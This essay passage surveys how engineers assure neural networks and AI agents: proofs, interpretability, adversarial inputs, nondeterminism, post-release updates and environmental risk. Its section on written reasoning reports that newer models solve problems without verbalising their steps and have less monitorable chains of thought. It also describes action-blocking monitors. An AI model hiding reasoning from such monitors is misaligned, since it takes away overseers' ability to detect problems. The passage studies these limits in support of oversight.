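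### Specifications that nobody wrote

Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Formal methods assume that engineers can determine what a system does from how they design and implement it. But the design of a machine-learning model specifies only how it learns, not what it learns. For example, two teams could use the same training program, one to produce a pedestrian detector from street scenes and the other to produce a tumour detector from X-rays. Even a perfect review of the program would not show what either model had learned to detect.

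This undermines the part of a safety integrity level that depends on rigorous development. Careful coding makes the training program more likely to work as intended, but the network's behaviour also depends on the data. Khlaaf still wants developers to apply conventional methods to the surrounding software, and cites a case where a "not a number" error in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration. She also wants them to extend formal methods to the data's lineage, meaning where it came from and what people did to it.

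In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe how an expert system's facts and rules imply a specification, which takes the place of a written one. In machine learning, developers supply the specification indirectly by choosing the data and the training objective, a formula that scores the model's performance. An assessor can check a model against its data, but the data may be a bad specification.

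In one medical example, developers wanted to help emergency doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A rule-based model learned from patient records that asthma lowered the risk from pneumonia, when it actually raises it. The hospitals had a policy of admitting pneumonia patients with asthma immediately, sometimes straight to critical care, and this extra treatment gave them better outcomes than other patients. The records did not show the policy, so the models could not account for it.

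The rule accurately summarised the data, so more records from the same hospitals would have supported it. Medical experts could recognise it as wrong because they could read it. Doctors rejected the project's most accurate model, a neural network, because they could not understand the reasons for its recommendations.

Kroll and Berzins find verification harder for learned systems but validation easier to support, because assessors can investigate how people collected, measured and labelled the data. The rules of an expert system, by contrast, can hide its builders' assumptions. The asthma case suggests a limit to this advantage, though, since nobody could have found the error from the data alone.

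### What a proof about a neural network covers

Harper's argument does not rule out proofs about learned systems, because a network is a fixed formula once training is over, and people can prove things about formulas.

Suppose a toy pedestrian detector receives two numbers between 0 and 1, where a is the brightness of the upper half of an image and b is the brightness of the lower half. It computes

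h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

score = 2h₁ − h₂

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0. For a photograph with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.9, so it reports a pedestrian.

Engineers can check whether it would still do so if each brightness changed by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. It is an example of interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through a network instead of single numbers.

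If the brightnesses can change by up to 0.2, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the score, so the proof fails. The detector is still stable, with a true minimum score of 0.1. The method combined the lowest h₁, which needs a = 0.6, with the highest h₂, which needs a = 1.0, but no image has both values of a. Kroll and Berzins explain that interval methods can handle large models but are incomplete in this way.

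Complete methods avoid the false alarm by tracking which combinations are possible. One way is to split the problem into cases according to whether each hidden unit (h₁ and h₂ here) is zero or positive. Two units give at most four cases, but 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The solvers eliminate most cases without examining them one by one, but this growth still limits the size of network they can handle.

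Even a complete proof shows only that the answer is stable near a given input. If the photograph shows a lamp post, the engineers have proved that the detector will keep calling it a pedestrian. A real pedestrian in dark clothes might give a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, for which the score is 0. The detector misses this person, and an equally valid proof shows that it will still miss them if each brightness changes by up to 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of research on robustness, which is stability under small changes, because safety requires accurate perception.

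The proof also assumes a definition of "small". If it covers only small changes in brightness, it doesn't cover a slight turn of the camera, which may change thousands of pixels a great deal, or a sticker on a road sign, which changes only a few pixels but changes them a lot.

Some proofs come closer to a real safety requirement. Kroll and Berzins describe how researchers verified properties of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Its designers could state requirements in physical quantities such as distance and speed, whereas a camera provides no such convenient description of a pedestrian.

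That network was small by the standards of 2022. In June 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that techniques for guaranteeing robustness worked only for fairly simple systems, not a self-driving car's object detector. Progress has been faster for conventional software, where Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale. In Harper's terms this is progress in design science, but people still have to decide what the software should do.

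Engineers can also prove which actions are safe for a machine without understanding the network that controls it. In a method that Kroll and Berzins describe, the network proposes each action, and a separate monitor blocks any action outside the set proved safe. But the proof depends on a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and engineers must still test whether that model is accurate.

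### Opacity and interpretability

Engineers do not at present understand how a large network produces its behaviour, so they cannot reason about it as they do about a brake. Anthropic's researchers write on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows" how modern language models work internally. Engineers can inspect every number inside a network, but there may be billions of them, and no one chose them individually for a purpose.

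Interpretability research tries to explain how these numbers produce the behaviour. The most ambitious version breaks a network into understandable parts and works out how they interact. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had linked some concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but considered this well short of the understanding needed for assurance.

Two leading interpretability teams have since turned to more limited goals. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team spent 2025 moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had focused on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but now gives more weight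 to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting misbehaviour as it happens.

One of the team's tools, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" even though the model writes only "Austin". A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average many of these tables to get a fixed translation from a layer's internal activity to words.

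Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement. Some positions in a text give very noisy tables that spoil the average, so the researchers group similar patterns of activity, compute a table for each group and largely discard the groups that translate badly. In their evaluations, this version was more reliable at revealing the intermediate steps a model used. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

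A tool like this can show an investigator what a model was representing during a particular run. Lindsey, whose team has recently put considerable effort into investigating misbehaviour, says such investigations often depend on this information. But the tool does not give an assessor a theory of what the model will do in untested situations.

How well assessors need to understand a system is debatable. Regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a comparable argument for AI when failures are not too serious and the testing is statistically valid. They reject it for applications such as flight control, where the tolerable failure rate is too low to demonstrate by testing alone.

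### Small changes in the input

Without a theory of how a network works, it is also hard to know which differences between inputs matter. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier gives a completely different answer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe more general versions of these "adversarial examples", including a single pattern that causes a particular classifier to make errors on any image it is laid over. Small stickers on real traffic signs can also cause classifiers to make errors.

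Kroll and Berzins explain that rejecting inputs unlike the training data fails as a defence against adversarial examples, because these may be very close to training examples by the usual measures of distance. They also cite research suggesting that adversarial examples may be an inherent feature of deep learning.

Conventional software can also change its output suddenly, as the drug pump did when it went from a right dose to a wrong one. But the limit of the pump's variable is visible in the program, so a tester who knows about it can try values on either side. A network with millions of inputs has boundaries in places that nobody chose, and testers have no list of them.

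A vision system can fail without an attacker. In 2000 Nancy Leveson told the safety mailing list about riding in a demonstration car for the American automated highway project. On a straight, closed track the car suddenly turned left, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. The driver explained that a shadow perhaps four inches wide had confused the vision system. Harper suspected that this system relied on hand-built symbolic models of its surroundings instead of learning.

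In 2018 a failure of perception led an Uber self-driving car to hit and kill a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and so never correctly predicted her path. Conventional engineering was partly at fault, because the car used a poor scheme for choosing between its sensors.

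### Different outputs for the same input

Conventional software produces the same error whenever the inputs, internal state and timing are the same. A language model, however, can give a right answer to a request and then a wrong one when the user repeats it.

When a language model gives different answers to identical requests, the main cause is usually randomness that was added deliberately. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, two identical requests have a 48% chance of getting different answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

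Always choosing the most probable token removes this source of variation, but others remain. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. On a busy server, the order of calculation can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

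An agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions) also depends on its surroundings. A web page may have changed since the last attempt, or a tool may respond too late. One different action early on can lead the agent to a different solution or to none.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this variation by giving an agent each task several times. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their score for consistent outcomes is

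consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. The first always completes eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two, so it scores 1, and a user can learn which tasks to give it. The second has an 80% chance of completing each task, so it scores 0.36 and will complete a given task five times in a row only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

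The researchers also compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. An auditor may care about these even when every attempt succeeds, because an agent that reaches the right result in a different way each time can fail in different ways.

A study of 15 models on two benchmarks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, had barely risen over 24 months of releases. The study identifies consistency and the ability to predict success as the areas most in need of research. These measurements predate the strongest models of late 2026.

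The measure of outcome consistency is partly tied to accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, while one that succeeds on 99% must score at least 0.96. Better models will therefore become more consistent on any fixed set of tasks, though people may respond by giving them harder ones. Running only a few attempts per task also inflates the score. With five attempts, an agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

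Developers could make a model give the same output every time it receives the same input by fixing both the random draws and the order of arithmetic. This would help investigators reproduce a failure, and American aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically. But it would not make the answers correct, and a customer who wrote "end my plan" might still get a different result from one who wrote "cancel my subscription".

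Because of this randomness, one successful run is weak evidence about the next. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 50, a single test has a 98% chance of missing it. Running the agent twice and comparing the results may expose an occasional mistake, but it won't expose one that the agent makes every time.

### Readable rules and written-out reasoning

An expert system can list the rules it used to reach a conclusion. This list records the computation itself, so if an engineer deletes one of the rules, the conclusion no longer follows unless other rules also support it. Harper considers expert systems acceptable for uses such as medical diagnosis, partly because their builders can represent risk explicitly and investigate what caused an unsafe decision.

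Readable rules can still produce bad results, even when each rule is reasonable. If one rule recommends penicillin for an infection and another forbids it for patients who are allergic to it, the two conflict when an allergic patient has an infection. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs to check, as well as larger combinations. Bloomfield and Rushby give inconsistent and incomplete sets of rules as one reason for the decline of expert systems. Kroll and Berzins describe automatic checks for contradictions, redundancy and circular reasoning, but say these are not complete verification. They add that tracing a decision through a set of rules does not explain why the rules are structured as they are.

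Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model uses this text, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. But it also calculates a great deal inside the network for every token, none of which has to appear in the text. So, unlike an expert system's list of rules, the written reasoning can omit a step that affected the answer or include one that made no difference.

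Harper raised a similar doubt about people. The theory that intelligence consists of logical reasoning drew on experiments in which psychologists asked people what they were thinking. Many researchers, he noted, distrusted such reports. His example was blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage. People with blindsight can't recognise objects and consider themselves blind, yet they flinch when something suddenly appears in front of them, and they can't rationally explain how they do it.

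Recent evidence suggests that models are increasingly able to leave steps out of their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is less useful for detecting problems. An assessor therefore can't assume that a harmless chain of thought reflects everything that led to an action, although neither finding shows that a particular piece of written reasoning is false.

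In October 2025 Anthropic reported some evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. Even if they sometimes can, that would not make their written reasoning complete, and an assessor would need to know how often introspection fails. Engineers can test a step in that reasoning by altering it and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same however they alter the step, the step probably had little influence on it.

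Any safety argument that relies on people or software reading a model's reasoning may be sound for one model and much weaker for its successor, even if the successor performs better on every task and its reasoning looks just as clear. Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

An assessor can sometimes check an AI system's result instead of assessing how the system produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it doesn't matter how the system produced a plan or a piece of software if a trustworthy independent tool can establish that the result meets its requirements. For example, a small conventional program can check a mathematical proof line by line. The approach doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because a tool that checked its answers would itself have to recognise pedestrians.

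## Systems that change after they have been assessed

Testing a neural network gives an assessor evidence about the version tested, even if the network is opaque. In 2000, Ken Frith asked the safety mailing list how anyone could assure something that changes itself while it learns. If a network adjusts its parameters every night, a proof about one version doesn't cover the version running the next day.

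Most AI products don't learn the way Frith had in mind. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues note in *AEGIS* (2026) that manufacturers generally lock medical AI once regulators authorise it. But developers replace locked systems with new versions and connect them to new tools, and the world around them changes too.

### Four kinds of change

A system learns in service when it adjusts its own parameters during use. Suppose a hospital has 50 drug pumps that each learn to suggest doses from what the nurses enter. After a month the hospital has 50 different programs, none of which is the one the assessors tested. It also can't pool the pumps' records, because one pump's good record over a year is weak evidence about a pump that learned from other nurses.

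A system can adjust its behaviour without learning in this sense. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot placing a mug. New observations change the robot's estimate of where things are, and so its next movement, but not its parameters. Assessors can test that ability in advance. A robot can also store records or skills in memory without changing its parameters, which is harder to assess because its behaviour next month may depend on what it stores before then.

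More often, developers retrain a system and update every copy to the new version. When a programmer changes one line of conventional code, reviewers can read the change and work out what depends on it. Retraining can change every number in a network, so reviewers have no short list of changes to read.

A model's overall score can stay almost the same even when retraining has caused it to miss many more cases. Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When they deliberately corrupted the new training data, the share of sepsis cases the model caught fell from 82% to 43%. Its AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, because AUC measures how reliably the model scores sepsis patients above other patients, not how many of them trigger an alarm.

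Developers can also change a system's tools or its prompt (the written instructions the model receives) without changing the model. A log of model versions would not record such a change. If an assistant drafts refund letters for a person to approve, its mistakes do little harm. If the company then lets it pay refunds directly, the same mistakes cost money. The old tests measured how often the assistant was wrong, but not how much its errors would cost under the new arrangement.

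Finally, a system's environment can change while the system stays the same. According to Harper, Mike Ellims wrote in the 2000 debate that embedded AI software creates a hazard only when it interacts with the outside world. Test results therefore describe how a system behaves in particular surroundings. If a hospital begins to treat older patients, some of the evidence goes out of date even though nobody has changed the software.

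Statisticians use "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Concept drift could occur if the hospitals that sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive treatment ended that policy, because these patients would look the same on arrival but more of them would die.

### How doubt about an update dominates the risk

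Suppose long service has convinced everyone that a controller fails dangerously once in a million hours. Its developers release an update. They are 95% sure that it is no worse, but there is a 5% chance that it fails a hundred times as often. The expected number of failures per million hours is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

Five of these six failures come from doubt about the update. More evidence about the old version would barely reduce the total, so the engineers need evidence about the update.

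The chance that the update improved the controller doesn't offset the chance that it made the controller worse. Adding a 5% chance that the update made it a hundred times better would lower the expected figure only from 5.95 to 5.90. The drop is small because an improvement can remove at most the one failure that was there before, while a mistake can add many.

The chance of a hundredfold deterioration would have to be at most 0.1% for the doubt to add no more than a tenth of the original failure rate. About 40,000 hours of running without a failure would reduce that chance from 5% to 0.1%. Demonstrating the original rate would take far more testing, because a system that had become a hundred times worse would soon fail. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles could run for 40,000 hours in total in a little over half a day, although the public would be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

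The developers would need to repeat the exercise for every release. If a system has twelve independent updates a year, and each has a 5% chance of making it seriously worse, the chance of at least one bad update is 46%. The 5% is an invented figure. In practice it would be a judgement, which a company could base on how often its earlier releases had made something seriously worse.

### Approving changes in advance

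When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it evaluates the device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Significant changes generally require a new submission. For AI, the agency now also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what a plan should contain.

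The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it plans to make, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Releasing a retrained model that misses a required result would deviate from the plan and probably require a new submission.

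The FDA will even consider plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. Of these rules, this comes closest to answering Frith. The regulator approves the limits and the tests in advance, without knowing exactly what the device will learn. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

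Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for retraining, and checked that it performed no worse than the original for particular subgroups. These checks guard against deterioration that an overall score can miss, but only in the subgroups examined.

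The choice of benchmark version also matters. If each release could be 1.5 percentage points worse than the one before, ten releases could lose 15 points. Afdideh and colleagues instead compare every candidate with one fixed reference. Their system tolerated a drop of 1.5 points. It sent one sepsis model for clinical review because the share of cases the model caught was 2.1 points below the reference's, though still above the minimum they had set.

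Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers who did the count called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the barriers to using the plans.

A plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this criticism of a proposal to introduce similar plans for medical devices in the European Union. The EU's AI Act already lets providers avoid a new assessment by defining future changes during the initial one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

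### Machinery that evolves and vehicles that update

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery will require special assessment procedures for machine-learning components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The EU can impose these procedures on grounds that include uncertainty in existing risk-assessment methods.

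The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine evolves in intended ways, if they are foreseeable when it goes on the market. The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. It must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The regulation also requires logs of safety-software versions to be kept for five years, solely to show that the machine complies if a national authority makes a reasoned request.

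Under these rules, a warehouse robot could learn quicker routes but could not raise its speed limit near people. This makes assessment easier because the limits stay fixed as the robot learns. But the manufacturer still has to work out which learned changes could be hazardous, since a quicker route might bring the robot closer to people.

The scope of the rules is also unclear. Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term might cover only systems that learn after installation, or also models that developers train and then freeze, which are far more common. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the machinery rules. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt these requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery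 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, requires manufacturers of road vehicles to assess whether a software update affects anything the vehicle's approval covered. The United States has no equivalent approval before release and relies heavily on recalls, which companies now often carry out through software updates.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled its software in December 2025 because the cars were driving past stopped school buses. The software prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, according to the regulator's record, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covers versions from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.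 These dates strongly suggest that one update introduced the hazard and another was meant to remove it.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that the recall involved 3,067 vehicles and that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, the earliest on 25 September, five weeks after the August release. Software updates can spread a repair as quickly as a fault, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

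The repair was also an update, so it too had to be assessed. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had fully implemented the fix and whether the recall sufficiently addressed the problem.

### Estimating risk continually

Instead of relying on an assessment made before release, engineers could keep estimating a system's risk while it operates. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to do this. They define risk as expected harm,

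R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

where ω stands for each possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it does and p(ω) is its probability. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing an injury that scores 100 for harm, and a 1 in 20 chance of causing damage that scores 1. Its risk is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 a day. The probabilities depend on where the robot works, so R can rise while the robot stays the same.

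Without observing R, CENTRY predicts how the system and its environment will interact, then measures the prediction error. It infers which hidden changes in the system's data, hardware or model could explain the error, and updates its estimates before predicting again. One part of the calculation tracks ordinary, fast-changing behaviour, while another tracks slow changes in the risk from each of the three components. Each component has a risk budget, and CENTRY adjusts how the system uses its components to keep the total risk within the combined budget.

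Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees, including limits on how long the method takes to detect a change, but only under stated assumptions. People must supply a scale for harm and set the budgets. Dividing risk among the three components is a working approximation, since behaviour alone may not show which one is responsible. The basic version also leaves out human oversight, external tools and the setting in which the system operates. Banerjee and Raju say that developers can add these, and for an AI agent they would have to, because a new tool can change the agent's risk even if its data, hardware and model stay the same.

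Unusual behavior is an imperfect sign of danger. The Waymo cars that passed school buses were following the priorities in their software, so a monitor that had learned to predict those cars might have found nothing unusual. Even the controller that an update made a hundred times worse would run for 10,000 hours on average between failures, so a monitor that waited for failures would be slow to detect the change. Relying on warning signs instead would require evidence that those signs precede failures.

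Afdideh and colleagues tested a simpler monitor on real data. It compares 34 measurements from a new batch of patients with those from earlier patients and flags the batch if they differ too much. It distinguished a second hospital from the first with an AUC of 0.82 for batches of 25 patients and 1.00 for batches of 100 or more. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, it gave no false alarms and flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from the second hospital. But it detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss the end of the asthma policy.

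### The risk of standing still

Freezing a system keeps the evidence about its software valid, but an outdated system can be dangerous too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually make a static model less accurate. It adds that the documentation and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models. In those cases, manufacturers freeze the model partly to avoid a new assessment, so their decision is not evidence that freezing is safer.

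Gradual deterioration is also harder for regulators to see than a violation that draws a citation, such as a car passing a school bus. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse-event reports about AI medical devices, which found that the FDA's database cannot record such decline because it does not count as an adverse event. Nobody files a report, for example, when a model's accuracy falls by half a point a month.

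The earlier arithmetic gives a rough comparison of the risks. A successful update might restore the controller to one failure per million hours, but with a 5% chance that the update instead makes it fail 100 times per million hours. Updating would then be the better choice only once the frozen version had deteriorated to about six failures per million hours. If testing reduces that chance to 0.1%, updating is better as soon as the frozen version exceeds about 1.1 failures per million hours. Developers who can test updates well can therefore reasonably update sooner than those who cannot.

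Afdideh and colleagues decide separately whether a new version of a model is fit to release and whether the current version is still safe. In one trial, they altered the data from 100 patients so severely that the current sepsis model failed on it. Their system raised an alarm about that model and approved its replacement. They argue that such an alarm strengthens the case for releasing the new version. The approval alone doesn't support this, because the replacement was tested on a fixed set of other patients, and passing that test is no evidence that it could cope with the altered data.

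In another trial, the current model was failing and the new one was unfit to release. In that situation, neither freezing nor updating the model helps, so the operator has to stop using the system or restrict where it works. Waymo has imposed such restrictions. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) issued a recall notice for cars that might drive into standing water on faster roads, and Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it developed a remedy. The following month, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall because cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could update the software.

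## Harm without a wrong decision: the environment's share of the risk

Waymo made its cars safer without improving their software by restricting their use in bad weather and on freeways, which changed the conditions they would meet. Harper argued more generally in 2000 that a large enough disturbance (an influence from the environment that pushes a system away from its intended state) can cause harm even when the system chose a reasonable action at the time. If so, better decisions alone cannot eliminate the risk.

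He therefore thought it was an open question whether anyone could claim that a self-flying aircraft would have a dangerous failure less than once in a billion hours, the usual target for an aircraft system's most serious failures.

### How large a disturbance a system can tolerate

Harper's doctoral research was on designing robots whose behaviour engineers could prove stable. Such a proof holds only while disturbances stay within certain bounds.

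A car that steers itself gives a simple example. Suppose it must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre of its lane. Each second the steering removes half of the car's current offset from the centre, and a crosswind adds a push of w metres:

next offset = 0.5 × current offset + w

If the car is at most 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane and the wind pushes it by at most 0.4 metres each second, its next offset is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8 metres, so it never leaves its lane, however long the wind blows. But if the wind pushes it by 0.5 metres every second, a car that starts in the centre will be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 metres away after one, two and three seconds. By the third second it has left its lane, although the steering has worked exactly as designed.

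The proof rules out harm only for disturbances up to the bound of 0.4 metres, but a larger disturbance does not always cause harm. A single push of 0.5 metres would have done no harm to a car in the centre. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing how often disturbances exceed the bound and how likely such a disturbance is to cause harm.

### The environmental limit and the 10% rule

Harper describes the limit in words, but a simple formula expresses it:

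total rate of harm = internal failure rate + (rate of disturbances beyond the bound × chance of harm from each)

Suppose that in one of every 100,000 landings the weather exceeds what an automatic landing system can tolerate, and that 1% of those landings end in an accident. The environment then causes one accident in ten million landings (10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷). If internal failures, which include wrong decisions as well as broken parts, cause one more accident in every 100 million landings (10⁻⁸), the total risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per landing.

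Making internal failures ten times rarer might take engineers years and would lower the total by only about 8%, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. Even a system that never failed internally would have an accident once every ten million landings on average. Halving the number of landings in which the weather exceeds the bound would lower the original total by 45%.

Harper suggests using historical data to estimate how often disturbances of each size occur, and then using those frequencies to estimate the environment's share of the risk. Reducing the internal failure rate below about 10% of the environmental rate may then not be worthwhile. In the example, engineers could stop at 10⁻⁸. He compares this to the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and leaves the statistical work for future research.

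This has a serious weakness as a stopping rule because it doesn't account for how much the next improvement would cost or how many people it would protect. If airlines make ten million landings a year with this system, reducing internal failures from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per landing prevents about one accident every 11 years. That would be well worth a month of extra testing, though perhaps not a complete redesign.

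The rule also allows the most internal failures in the systems that cope worst with their surroundings. If a system handled wind so badly that the weather exceeded the bound once in 1,000 landings instead of once in 100,000, the environmental rate would be 10⁻⁵. The rule would then allow an internal failure rate of 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times as many dangerous internal failures as before.

Estimating the environmental rate is hard too. If a kind of disturbance occurs on average once in 100,000 landings, a record of 100,000 landings has a 37% chance of containing none. The two parts of the formula may also overlap, because heavy rain can both make a runway slippery and expose a fault in a sensor. The formula still helps engineers see which part of the risk is larger.

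### The landing at Warsaw

Harper cites the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as an example of the environment overriding a sound design. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

The aircraft was arriving from Frankfurt with 64 passengers and six crew. Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction, which can reduce the wings' lift close to the ground. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, pilots who expect windshear often fly faster to keep some speed in reserve, but if the airspeed doesn't drop, the aircraft lands too fast and may have trouble stopping. The Lufthansa crew added speed, as their manual allowed.

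The tower reported a wind of 25 kilometres per hour (about 13 knots), which would have been mostly a headwind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and by the time the aircraft touched down it had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the landing limit of 10 knots. The tower's wind data were out of date, although an instrument in the cockpit displayed the actual wind.

At 50 feet the aircraft's airspeed was 159 knots, compared with a normal landing speed of 130. Because of the tailwind, its ground speed was 172 knots, or nearly 320 kilometres per hour. The pilot had banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first.

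| Seconds after first contact | Metres from the start of the runway | Speed over the ground, knots | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main wheels touch |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully open |
| about 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Engines reach full reverse thrust |
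| 31 | about 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after the right wheels touched. When nothing happened, he asked the other pilot to help. The bounce of the right wheels had given both men the false impression that the aircraft was fully on the ground.

The embankment carried a radio aerial that guided aircraft to the runway. The collision killed the pilot in the right-hand seat and started a fire. An unconscious passenger died from the smoke.

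### The braking logic

After landing, an A320 slows down using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards.

The spoilers opened only if each of the two main landing-gear legs carried at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The reversers required weight on both legs. The wheel brakes required the wheels on both sides to reach 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated, regardless of the weight on the legs. Conditions like these protect an aircraft in flight. For example, an aircraft could drop if its spoilers opened fully just above the runway. The crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

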